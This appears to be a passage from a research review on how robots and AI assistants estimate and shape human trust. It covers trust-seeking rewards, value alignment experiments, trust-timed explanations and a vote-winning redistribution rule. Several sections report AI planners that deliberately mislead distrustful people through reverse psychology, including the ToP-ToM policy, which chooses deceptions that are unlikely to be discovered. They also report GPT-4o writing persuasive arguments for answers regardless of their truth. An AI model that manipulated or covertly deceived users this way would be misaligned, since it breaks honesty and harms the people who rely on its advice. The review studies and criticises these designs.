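To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward to the task reward, R:

R(k) + λ(k) × A(k), with λ(k) = 80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5k)).

A(k) is 1 if the recommendation matches what is at site k and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last.

At a site with a 6% chance of a threat, honest advice proves correct with probability 0.94 and misleading advice with probability 0.06. At the first site, the expected added reward is therefore about 27 points higher for honest advice, which outweighs the 13 points saved by misleading a person whose trust is 0.33. At the fifth site, it is only 5 points higher, which would not be enough if later sites made no difference. In the simulations, the planner gave honest advice at most levels of trust when several sites remained, but still misled distrustful people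 at the last site.

The researchers simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of assumption, actual behaviour and reward. The table shows the average cost of a mission, and then final trust, when people start with trust of 0.33 and the robot has an accurate scanner.

| Planner assumes | Person's actual behaviour | Task reward only | With trust-seeking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | 768 (trust 0.22) | 833 (trust 0.35) |
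| Reverse psychology | Disuse | 809 (trust 0.22) | 763 (trust 0.35) |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | 878 (trust 0.48) | 877 (trust 0.48) |
| Disuse | Disuse | 711 (trust 0.48) | 713 (trust 0.48) |

If people really do the opposite, the trust-seeking reward lowers the team's score by 65 points per mission, or about 8%. It doesn't seem to make the robot fully honest, since trust ends at 0.35, compared with 0.48 when the planner assumes disuse and misleading people has no benefit. When people start with trust of 0.67, the added reward barely changes the average score, which rises from 798 to 801.

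The manipulation helps people who do the opposite of advice they distrust, since they lose 110 points more when the advice is honest (878 compared with 768). But people who merely ignore such advice lose 98 points more if the robot wrongly assumes they will do the opposite (809 compared with 711). Guo and colleagues also warn that manipulation could eventually make people stop using the robot. The table leaves out this risk because their simulated people cannot stop.

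The weight of 80 in the formula was one the researchers picked for the simulation. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, derived a weight from ε, the largest loss of task reward that the designer will accept. At each step, the robot receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives a score to each state of trust, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole mission the intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last states. If Φ varies little enough between the possible last states, the loss cannot exceed ε.

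These simulations also assumed reverse psychology. With ε at 0, the robot misled people whose trust was below about one half. With ε at 30, it misled them over a smaller range of trust, and with ε at 300 it was honest in most states. The guarantee at 300 is loose, because the penalty in the 2021 simulations was about 53 points per site, and at that rate even an endless mission would total only about 530 points once later sites are discounted.

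### ToP-ToM and deception that stays hidden

In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied reverse psychology in a card game where bad advice may be discovered. The name stands for a trust-aware robot policy with theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe.

In their version of Cheat, an opponent puts cards face down and claims they have a certain rank. The person can accept the claim or call "cheating", which turns the cards over. The robot is on the person's team and advises them whether to call. It knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the person does not know this.

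The simulated person is more likely to call after advice to call only if their trust is above 0.5. Below that, the advice has the opposite effect, and the robot can use reverse psychology in two situations:

- If the opponent is honest, the robot advises calling. The person does not call, the cards stay face down and trust does not change.
- If the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against calling. The person calls, the cards show that the advice was wrong and trust falls.

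So the opponent never tells the person about the deception. The person finds evidence of it by calling.

Yu and colleagues trained three policies on 8,000 simulated games. The team-performance policy received a reward only for changes in the number of cards each side held. The global-trust policy also received a reward equal to the robot's estimate of the person's trust. ToP-ToM received this extra reward only when the estimate was below 0.5. The table shows the number of successful uses of reverse psychology on people with low trust, and the share of all decisions in which the person judged the opponent correctly.

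| Policy | Opponent cheated, cards turned over | Opponent honest, cards hidden | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 3,484 | 454 | 74% |
| Global trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 68% |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 | 63% |

ToP-ToM used reverse psychology 58% less often overall than the team-performance policy, but more than three times as often when the cards stayed hidden. Its manipulation went unexposed 88% of the time, compared with 12% for the team-performance policy. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance, because hidden reverse psychology helps the team without reducing trust. But the person is still misled, and now has little chance of finding out. ToP-ToM also gave up most of the benefit of the robot's inside knowledge, since people whose robot advised at random judged correctly 61% of the time.

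The extra reward is also flawed because it grows as trust rises towards 0.5 and then drops to zero, so the policy gets more reward by keeping trust just below 0.5. The accuracy figures suggest this may have happened. If the overall figures pool all decisions, they imply that trust was low in about 30% of decisions under ToP-ToM and about 12% under the global-trust policy.

The simulation probably also understates the damage done when a robot is caught deceiving someone. Yu and colleagues warn that trust may collapse when people discover a deception, but their simulated person reacts to a deception as they would to an honest mistake. The researchers left tests with real people for future work.

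### How estimating trust makes manipulation possible

All three card-game policies could use the estimate of trust, so the difference between them comes from the reward. Rewarding estimated trust discouraged only the deceptions that would lower the estimate, so the robot could still use others. More accurate predictions of when people will notice a deception would make it easier for the robot to choose ones that don't lower the estimate.

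A robot can also use its estimate of trust to decide whom to mislead. Suppose that half of the people at the 6% site have trust of 0.67 and half have trust of 0.33, and that the reverse psychology model is correct. A robot that cannot tell them apart expects people to follow its advice half the time, so it gains nothing by misleading them. If it can estimate each person's trust, it gives honest advice to the trusting half and misleading advice to the others. The average loss then falls from about 31 to 25 points, entirely because the robot misleads the distrustful people.

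In this example the person shares the benefit, so the manipulation is not exploitation. It would be exploitation if the robot optimized only for speed. At a dangerous site, such a robot would recommend the gear to a distrustful person so that they went in without it. The trust-seeking reward would not prevent this, because the recommendation matches the threat and the robot would receive the reward even if the person was injured.

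### Experiments with people

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) tested a trust-seeking reward with 45 people. Each searched 100 simulated sites with advice from a drone and rated their trust on a slider after every site. The planner used a reverse-psychology model, in which the less people trust the drone, the more likely they are to do the opposite of what it advises. The reward's weight on gaining trust fell with the square root of the number of sites remaining.

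Every participant worked with the same planner, so the experiment cannot show whether the trust-seeking reward reduced manipulation or improved results. Mangalindan and colleagues did have each person work with two versions of their grocery robot, but neither version had a reward for trust.

The 2022 experiment showed that a simple model can follow trust fairly closely. The model was adjusted to each person's ratings as the task went on, and its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhat and colleagues sorted people into three groups: those whose trust was predictable and generally high, those whose trust was predictable and generally low, and those whose trust changed rapidly. If people who distrusted the robot did the opposite of what it recommended, the second group would be the easiest to manipulate.

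The researchers then replaced the reverse psychology model with one in which people who don't follow the advice usually choose the action they expect to be better. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), this change makes a trust-seeking reward unnecessary as long as the robot's values match the person's. As in the disuse model, recommending an action never makes the person less likely to take it, so the planner has no reason to recommend the opposite of what it prefers.

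Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens when the values do and do not match. Students searched 40 sites in each of three missions and chose whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protected a soldier's health but took about 15 seconds. Each student worked with three versions of the adviser:

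- The non-learner kept fixed weights for health and time, and assumed that the person had the same ones.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights from their choices and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still pursued its own fixed goal.
- The adaptive learner made the same estimate and adopted the person's weights as its goal.

In one experiment with 24 people, the learning began with no information about what people value. Performance in the table is a weighted sum of the health and time left, using the weights each person stated.

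| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The first two versions of the robot had the same goal but different information about the person, and they got similar results. Trust rose significantly when the robot adopted the person's goal. This is fairly direct evidence that changing the robot's goal mattered more to people than improving its predictions, although 24 participants are too few to rule out a small benefit from better predictions.

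Performance did not differ significantly. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the same 24 participants, suggests that people had enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive learner may have gained their trust mainly by recommending what they would have done anyway.

In the other experiment, with 30 people, all three versions started from weights estimated from earlier participants. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for every version, but people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

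Matching a person's values does not guarantee their trust either. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, an extremely cautious robot lost the trust of an equally cautious person because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and protection against an unlikely threat usually turns out to be unnecessary. Rewarding a robot for gaining trust could therefore lead it to give advice that usually looks right, even when a rare injury would be severe enough to justify the precaution.

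### Do distrustful people do the opposite?

The 24-person experiment also provides a rough check on the reverse psychology model. In the simulations, the model assumes that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.42, which would mean about 17 matching choices out of 40, but there were 28. Average trust in the adaptive learner was 0.65, which would mean 26, but there were nearly 36. In the 30-person experiment, people also agreed with all three versions more often than the model predicts.

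These figures fit the newer model better. People who followed the non-learner's advice 42% of the time and otherwise made their own choice would match it 28 times if about half of their own choices happened to agree with it. However, a trust slider may not measure the probability of following advice, and averages could hide a few people who do the opposite of what the robot advises.

A better test would vary the advice at random between sites that look equally dangerous. Among people with trust of 0.33, the reverse psychology model predicts that recommending protection lowers the chance that they use it by 33 percentage points, while the disuse model predicts an increase of the same size. Until someone observes that decrease, a planner that uses the reverse psychology model risks misleading people who would have done better with honest advice.

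## Assistants that change their explanations according to the user's trust

The simulated robots described so far lowered people's trust by failing on purpose, or misled people whose trust was already low. An assistant can also influence trust openly, by giving people reasons to accept or doubt its advice. The aim is then appropriate trust rather than high trust. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) defines trust calibration as the match between people's trust in an AI and what the AI can do.

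### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. To identify either, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone, which they can learn by asking for a first answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can't learn anything about reliance from cases in which the first answer already agrees with the advice.

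The table therefore covers only disagreements. It uses invented numbers for a person who disagreed with an assistant on 20 questions, each with two possible answers.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Suitable reliance on the assistant | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 2 |
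| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Suitable self-reliance | 6 |

The under-reliance rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and the over-reliance rate is 2 out of 8, also 25%. The person answers 15 of the 20 questions correctly. Someone who always followed the advice would get 12 right, and someone who always ignored it would get 8.

The sum of the two rates, 50% here, is a useful measure because

under-reliance + over-reliance = 1 − [P(switch | advice right) − P(switch | advice wrong)].

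The two rates sum to 100% for anyone who is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong, including people who always follow it and people who never do. Making people more trusting or more suspicious of all advice lowers one rate and raises the other. The sum falls only if people get better at telling good advice from bad.

### Explanations timed by reported trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that gives explanations only when a person's trust is very low or very high. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Without help, the first group got 67% right and the doctors got 74%.

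Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave a first answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help them, based on everything so far.

The assistant was simulated by a program that drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% for each problem and gave the right answer with that probability. A second version for the science task was overconfident, meaning its chance of being right was lower than the confidence it displayed. The first version was right 71% of the time and the second 64%.

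In a preliminary study of 80 people, where the assistant gave no explanations, participants switched to its answer more often after reporting higher trust. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried two kinds of explanation, which the language model GPT-4o had written in advance:

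- A supporting explanation argues for the assistant's answer. People in the adaptive group saw one when their last trust rating was 4 or lower, and had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer.
- A counter-explanation gives one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. People in the adaptive group saw one when their last rating was 9 or 10.

The researchers tested each kind in a separate experiment with three groups. One group never saw explanations, one always saw them, and an adaptive group saw them only at the chosen levels of trust. Each group had 30 people in the science settings and 20 in the medical one. The table compares the adaptive group with the group that never saw explanations, at the moments when trust was low or high enough to trigger an explanation. The ranges in the table cover the three settings.

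| | Supporting explanations, low trust | Counter-explanations, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error they were meant to reduce | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Sum of both error rates | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

Most of the improvements from supporting explanations and all of the improvements from counter-explanations were statistically significant. In at least one setting, counter-explanations reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance by more than they reduced over-reliance alone, so people there must also have rejected correct advice less often. They apparently weighed the reasons rather than just becoming more doubtful.

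Srinivasan and Thomason tried combining the two kinds in two settings, and it gave the highest accuracy in both. They also tested the combination on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 people. When trust was low or high, people with the adaptive assistant got 67.8% of their final answers right, compared with 58.4% for people who saw no explanations. Their error rates added up to 68.2%, compared with 83.5% for the other group. They were therefore about 32 percentage points more likely to switch when the advice was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 17 points for the other group.

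Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, these comparisons could make the effect look larger or smaller than it is. Explanations can change trust, so the people whose trust is low later in the session may differ between groups. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem. The adaptive groups did better on that comparison in nearly every case, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

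### Arguments made to order

GPT-4o was instructed to write a convincing supporting explanation even if it did not believe the answer. A distrustful person therefore saw an equally forceful argument whether the assistant was right or wrong. The counter-explanations were also written on instruction. For example, one science question was why water dissolves salts so well. The answer is water's strong polarity, but the counter-explanation suggested that low pH might help to dissolve some salts.

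Adjusting explanations to the user's trust is more honest than dropping a bottle on purpose, because people can examine an argument. But a company that wanted customers to accept as much advice as possible could use the same trust ratings to send persuasive explanations to doubtful customers, and never warn anyone. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using such models to mislead people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust. Their rule aims for accuracy and treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although a clinic might consider it worse for a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis than to reject a right one.

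### Predicting trust without asking

All of these experiments with people used the trust that participants reported, so they test whether knowing a person's trust helps, not whether an attitude model can predict it. The assistant also followed a fixed rule instead of planning ahead, so it did not account for how an explanation might change trust later.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested predictions only on recorded data. They used 45 sessions to set up five methods of estimating trust and another 30 sessions, or 900 problems, to check them. One method keeps a running score, τ, of the assistant's record:

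τ(new) = r × (±1) + (1 − r) × τ(old),

adding +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with r setting how fast old results fade. The table also gives F1, a measure of how well a method detects moments of high or low trust. An F1 of 0.5 could mean, for example, that the method finds half of the low-trust moments and that half of its alarms are false.

| What the estimate is based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
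|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Assistant's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

An assistant that relied on these estimates would often explain at the wrong moments and miss many of the right ones. Better estimates may be possible, because the first four methods ignore whether the person followed the advice. In the missile-defence game described earlier, the time people spent aiming for themselves was closely related to their trust.

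Another approach infers a person's trust from a series of decisions. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a rule by Okamura that compares the success rate a person seems to expect from an AI with the AI's true success rate. The rule detects too much or too little trust only after the person has acted on that trust several times. The paper proposes a method for predicting in advance when trust will be too high or too low.

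For some tasks, it may be simpler to keep asking users how much they trust the assistant. In a separate check, asking did little to change behaviour. People who reported their trust after every problem had a final accuracy of 61.9%, compared with 60.2% for people who did not, and the two groups relied on the assistant to a similar degree. However, people at work may be less patient with repeated questions than paid participants.

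### A display controlled by trust and workload

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that does estimate trust during the task. In the paper's game, a person searches 15 buildings and chooses light or heavy armour for each. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour adds a 20-second penalty. Half the buildings contain gunmen. A robot recommends which armour to wear and is right 70% of the time.

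The planner controls how much information the robot shows. The low display gives only the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium display adds a bar showing the level of danger the robot has sensed, and the high display also adds seven thermal images from inside the building. More information helps people spot mistakes but takes longer to read.

The planner is a POMDP with two hidden variables, trust and workload, each low or high. It observes whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to respond. The chance of moving between states depends on the recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the display.

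To estimate these chances, the researchers used data from 196 people, who each completed one mission with each display and together made 8,820 decisions. They did not collect trust ratings for the model. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. If the planner initially considers the two levels equally likely, one accepted recommendation raises the probability of high trust to 99.7%. "Trust" in this model is therefore almost the same as having just followed the advice. An action model that used the person's last response, along with the display and the robot's record, would make nearly identical predictions.

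Workload is harder to infer from a single response. Response times average about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state, but the two ranges overlap.

### When to encourage trust in the robot

The best level of trust in this game depends on the recommendation. After advice to wear light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following it takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. The same calculation gives the other average times.

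| Robot's advice | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Someone who knows only the robot's recommendation should always wear heavy armour. So the planner tries to keep trust high when the robot recommends heavy armour, and to keep it from getting too high when the robot recommends light armour.

Its objective is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the search time that results from each decision and one for the response time. With equal weights, it never uses the high display and mostly uses the medium one. When the search-time penalty has 91% or 95% of the weight, it uses the high display if trust is very likely to be high.

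This calculation probably undervalues the thermal images. The planner calculates the penalty for following advice from the type of advice alone, so in its model the images change how often people follow a recommendation but not whether they reject the wrong ones. But a person who could always tell from the images whether gunmen were present would need an average of 5 seconds per building, compared with 7 for always wearing heavy armour.

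### Results of the adaptive display

Akash and colleagues tested the planner in two new experiments and analysed data from 100 people in the first and 97 in the second. Each person completed three missions. In the first experiment, the high display was always on in one mission, and the planner controlled the display in the other two, with decisions given 50% of the weight in one and 95% in the other. The second experiment compared the planner, with decisions given 91% of the weight, with constant medium and constant high displays.

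The constant high display led to the best decisions, while the low and medium ones led to the fastest responses. The planner's results were in between on both measures. At 91%, people made better decisions than with the constant medium display but took longer to respond.

The planner therefore let designers choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. But switching at random between the low and high displays would probably also have given intermediate speed and accuracy. To show that the estimates of trust and workload helped, the planner would have to produce better decisions than random switching at the same response time, and the experiments did not include random switching.

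### Simulated readers of X-rays

*Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2023) does include a random comparison. It simulates people judging whether X-rays show viral pneumonia, with an assistant whose advice is right 60% of the time. Before giving its advice, the assistant can show a disclaimer, ask the person what they noticed in the image, or do neither. The person's reply does not change the advice.

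The simulated people were based on 118 participants in an earlier experiment. Those participants changed their first answer to match the advice in 26% of trials with no extra message, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% with the request, so both messages slightly reduced reliance.

The planner has three levels of trust as its hidden state. It estimates them from a measure of how readily a person accepts advice,

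c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2,

where H is the share of right advice the person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a c of about −0.55. A negative value means that they lean towards accepting.

After every 20 images, the planner chooses which message, if any, to show with the next 20. Half of the images come with known answers, which the planner uses to estimate c and check whether accuracy has improved.

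| How the assistant chooses its messages | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Planner | 63% |
| No messages | 58% |
| Random | 55% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Herse and colleagues conclude that badly timed messages can be worse than none. But accepting every recommendation would have scored about 60%, so the planner gained only about 3 percentage points over that simple rule.

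The simulation also gives little evidence that tracking trust helps. Each simulated person responds to a given message in the same way throughout, except for differences due to the difficulty of the image. The planner can therefore succeed by finding the message that suits each person and continuing to use it. A program that tried each message a few times and kept the best one might have done as well without estimating trust.

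### How much the timing matters

Always giving explanations does not reliably help. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes mixed results from attempts to improve reliance and notes that studies have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions. The participants' accuracy did not meaningfully change.

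Srinivasan and Thomason's groups that always saw explanations fit this pattern. Always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and always showing counter-explanations made people with high trust do worse when the assistant was overconfident. The adaptive groups generally did better, which is the best evidence in these studies that timing matters. However, the reported significance tests only compare the adaptive groups with the groups that saw no explanations.

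The adaptive groups also saw fewer explanations. With the well-calibrated assistant, constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance among science participants whose trust was low, while adaptive ones reduced it. Both groups saw the same kind of explanation when trust was low, so the difference must come from what they had seen earlier or from which people had low trust by then. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations saw so many misleading ones that they stopped believing them. An assistant that gave explanations rarely and at random might avoid this just as well.

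Part of the benefit may also come from slowing people down. In another experiment, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A 10-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. But this message came before the advice, whereas the 15-second wait with supporting explanations came after it, so the separate effects of the wait and the explanation remain unknown.

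The trust experiments did not include a group that saw the same number of explanations at random times. Adding one would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right moments. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with a similar control, in which some participants received a randomly chosen type of assistance on each question.

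Other groups could test whether trust is the best way to decide when to give counter-explanations. An assistant could instead give them whenever its confidence is low, or, as in *Who Should I Trust*, compare its chance of being right with the person's. Very high trust is not a mistake if the assistant is much more accurate than the person. An assistant could also learn from a few decisions who tends to follow wrong advice, since participants in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) over-relied at stable rates throughout the study. If explanations timed by predicted trust did no better than these alternatives, the assistant would not need an attitude model.

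## A redistribution rule trained to win simulated votes

The assistants that timed their explanations used people's trust to decide when to argue and when to warn, but their goal was accuracy. Designers can also make people's approval the goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) studied a rule that divides money among four players. They trained it to win votes from simulated players, then let real players vote between it and rival rules. The same research group later trained the planner for the shared pool, with earnings instead of votes as the goal.

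### The investment game

A game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, a player receives an endowment of e coins and contributes any whole number of them, c, to a public fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule divides it into payouts. A player whose payout is y finishes the round with e − c + y coins. One player receives 10 coins every round. The other three receive the same amount as each other, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

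If the rule divides the fund equally, each contributed coin grows to 1.6, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. So each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

Koster and colleagues compared their trained rule with three others. The table shows what these would pay in a round where the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the other three players have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The fund is then 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins.

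| Rule | How it divides the fund | Payout to richest player | Payout to each other player | Richest player's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of the endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in this example would have done better to keep all 10 coins. In a first experiment with 756 people, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one.

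### Votes with consequences

In the elections, each group of four players first played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under each of two rules. The players then voted for one of the two rules and played four more rounds for money. Each vote for a rule raised its chance of being used in those four rounds by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

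This kind of vote is a rating with consequences, like the decision to keep or drop a partner in the Coins game. Each player cast only one vote for 20 rounds of play. Players knew the rules only as referees A and B, and had to learn from experience how they worked.

### A simulated person in two parts

Each simulated player consists of an action model and an attitude model. The action model is a recurrent network that imitates people's contributions. After every round, it receives all four players' endowments, contributions, contributions relative to endowment, and payouts. It then predicts how likely the player is to contribute each possible number of coins, from 0 to 10, in the next round. Koster and colleagues trained it on 4,809 ten-round games from pilot experiments.

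The attitude model is a formula for the final vote. If A and B are the two rules, a player votes for A with probability

p(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and d is the difference between the player's total payouts under A and under B, divided by their endowment per round. The formula is a logistic function with a slope of 1.4, so a difference of zero gives an even chance.

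Suppose a player with 4 coins per round receives payouts of 48 coins in the game under A and 44 under B. Then d is 12 − 11 = 1, and the player votes for A with probability 0.80. For a player with 10 coins per round, the same 4 extra coins make d only 0.4, and the probability is 0.64.

Koster and colleagues wrote the formula themselves rather than training it with the network. In pilot experiments, payout relative to endowment had best predicted people's votes, so they based the formula on it and set the slope by hand. They report that a wide range of slopes led to similar redistribution rules. The formula does not use the network's internal state, and the network does not receive the predicted vote, so a simulated player's opinion of a rule does not itself affect what the player contributes. The opinion and the contribution both depend only on what has happened in the game.

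The formula also counts payouts rather than earnings. For example, a player with 10 coins per round might contribute 20 more coins in total under A than under B and get 16 more back. They would end up 4 coins poorer under A, but d is 1.6, so the formula gives them a 0.90 probability of voting for A. A rule trained on this formula could in principle win simulated votes by encouraging contributions that leave people poorer. The formula worked in the pilots presumably because people who received larger payouts usually earned more too.

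### Training the rule

The redistribution rule is another neural network. It receives the current round's endowments and contributions and outputs the share of the fund that each player gets. It has no memory, so it cannot reward or punish anyone for earlier rounds. Unlike the adversary MAX, it also doesn't receive the round number.

To choose a rival for training, Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among mixtures of the three standard rules, with simulated players as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule won. In each training step, the simulated players then played 512 games under the rule in training and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. Pairing these games gave 2,048 predicted votes. The training procedure adjusted the network to raise the average of

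p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄,

the expected number of votes from a group of four, and repeated this 10,000 times.

The objective covers all ten rounds, so training favors a rule that keeps people contributing. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the trained rule rewards people for the share of their endowment that they contribute. The main difference is that it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. This threshold discourages free riding and applies to rich and poor players alike.

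### The elections

In elections with new players, the trained rule received 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. All three majorities were statistically significant.

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) lists the votes for each set of endowments and the vote shares the simulated players predicted. The table gives the trained rule's actual vote share, with the predicted share in brackets.

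| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.1% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.9% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) |

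The votes in the last column add up to 951 out of 1,768, which is 53.8%. The published 54.5% uses a total of 1,744. The larger total is probably correct, because it also fits the reported number of participants.

When inequality was greatest, the trained rule had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. It received 47.4% of the votes when Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions, and 43.5% when the endowments were 10, 2, 2 and 2. The second result would be a statistically significant loss if every vote were independent, but players in the same group had played the same games, so it is less certain.

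### How well the formula predicted votes

The simulated players predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 contests in the table, but they were much worse at predicting the margin. They always predicted that the trained rule would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, with 51% to 52% of the vote, while its real share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

In the last row, everyone has the same endowment, so contributing a given share of it always means contributing the same number of coins. This makes the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules identical, so the two contests can be combined for a closer check. The trained rule won about 63% of the combined votes, whereas the simulated players had predicted 52% in both contests.

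So real players liked something about the trained rule that the simulation did not capture. The error could be in the predicted contributions or in the voting formula. Some evidence points to the formula, because when Koster and colleagues modelled real votes using payouts and contributions, people favoured the trained rule over these two rivals by more than those measures explained.

Players also answered seven questions after voting. Their answer about which referee would be better for them individually was by far the strongest predictor of their vote, but their answers about fairness, collaboration and transparency also predicted it. A formula based on payouts alone captures these opinions only to the extent that they correlate with payouts. The formula was accurate enough to produce a popular rule, but it would poorly predict how popular a particular rule will be.

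### Human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested the trained rule against human referees. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they received. The referees divided the fund in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the settings where winning had been hardest for the trained rule. The trained rule received 62.4% of the players' votes (63.3% in the preprint).

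The human referees were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. Unlike the trained rule, they could take earlier rounds into account. But they had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, while the network had trained on millions of simulated games. The simulated players voted by the same formula in both cases. The network therefore found a better rule than people did after brief practice, but more experienced referees might have done better.

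### Training with rational players

The most informative comparison about prediction replaced the imitation network with rational simulated players. These players know exactly how the rule works. After each round, they change their contribution in whichever direction would have earned them more in that round if everyone else's contributions had stayed the same. They differ in how much they contribute at first and how fast they adjust.

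Koster and colleagues trained a second redistribution rule on these players and held an election between the two rules with 736 new people. The second rule lost, with 42.8% of the votes.

Both kinds of simulated player voted by the same formula, which came from human data, and both rules were designed to maximize the number of predicted votes. The election therefore tests the action model, not the attitude model. It shows that a rule wins more votes when its designers predict contributions with simulated players that imitate people than with ones that are assumed to be rational.

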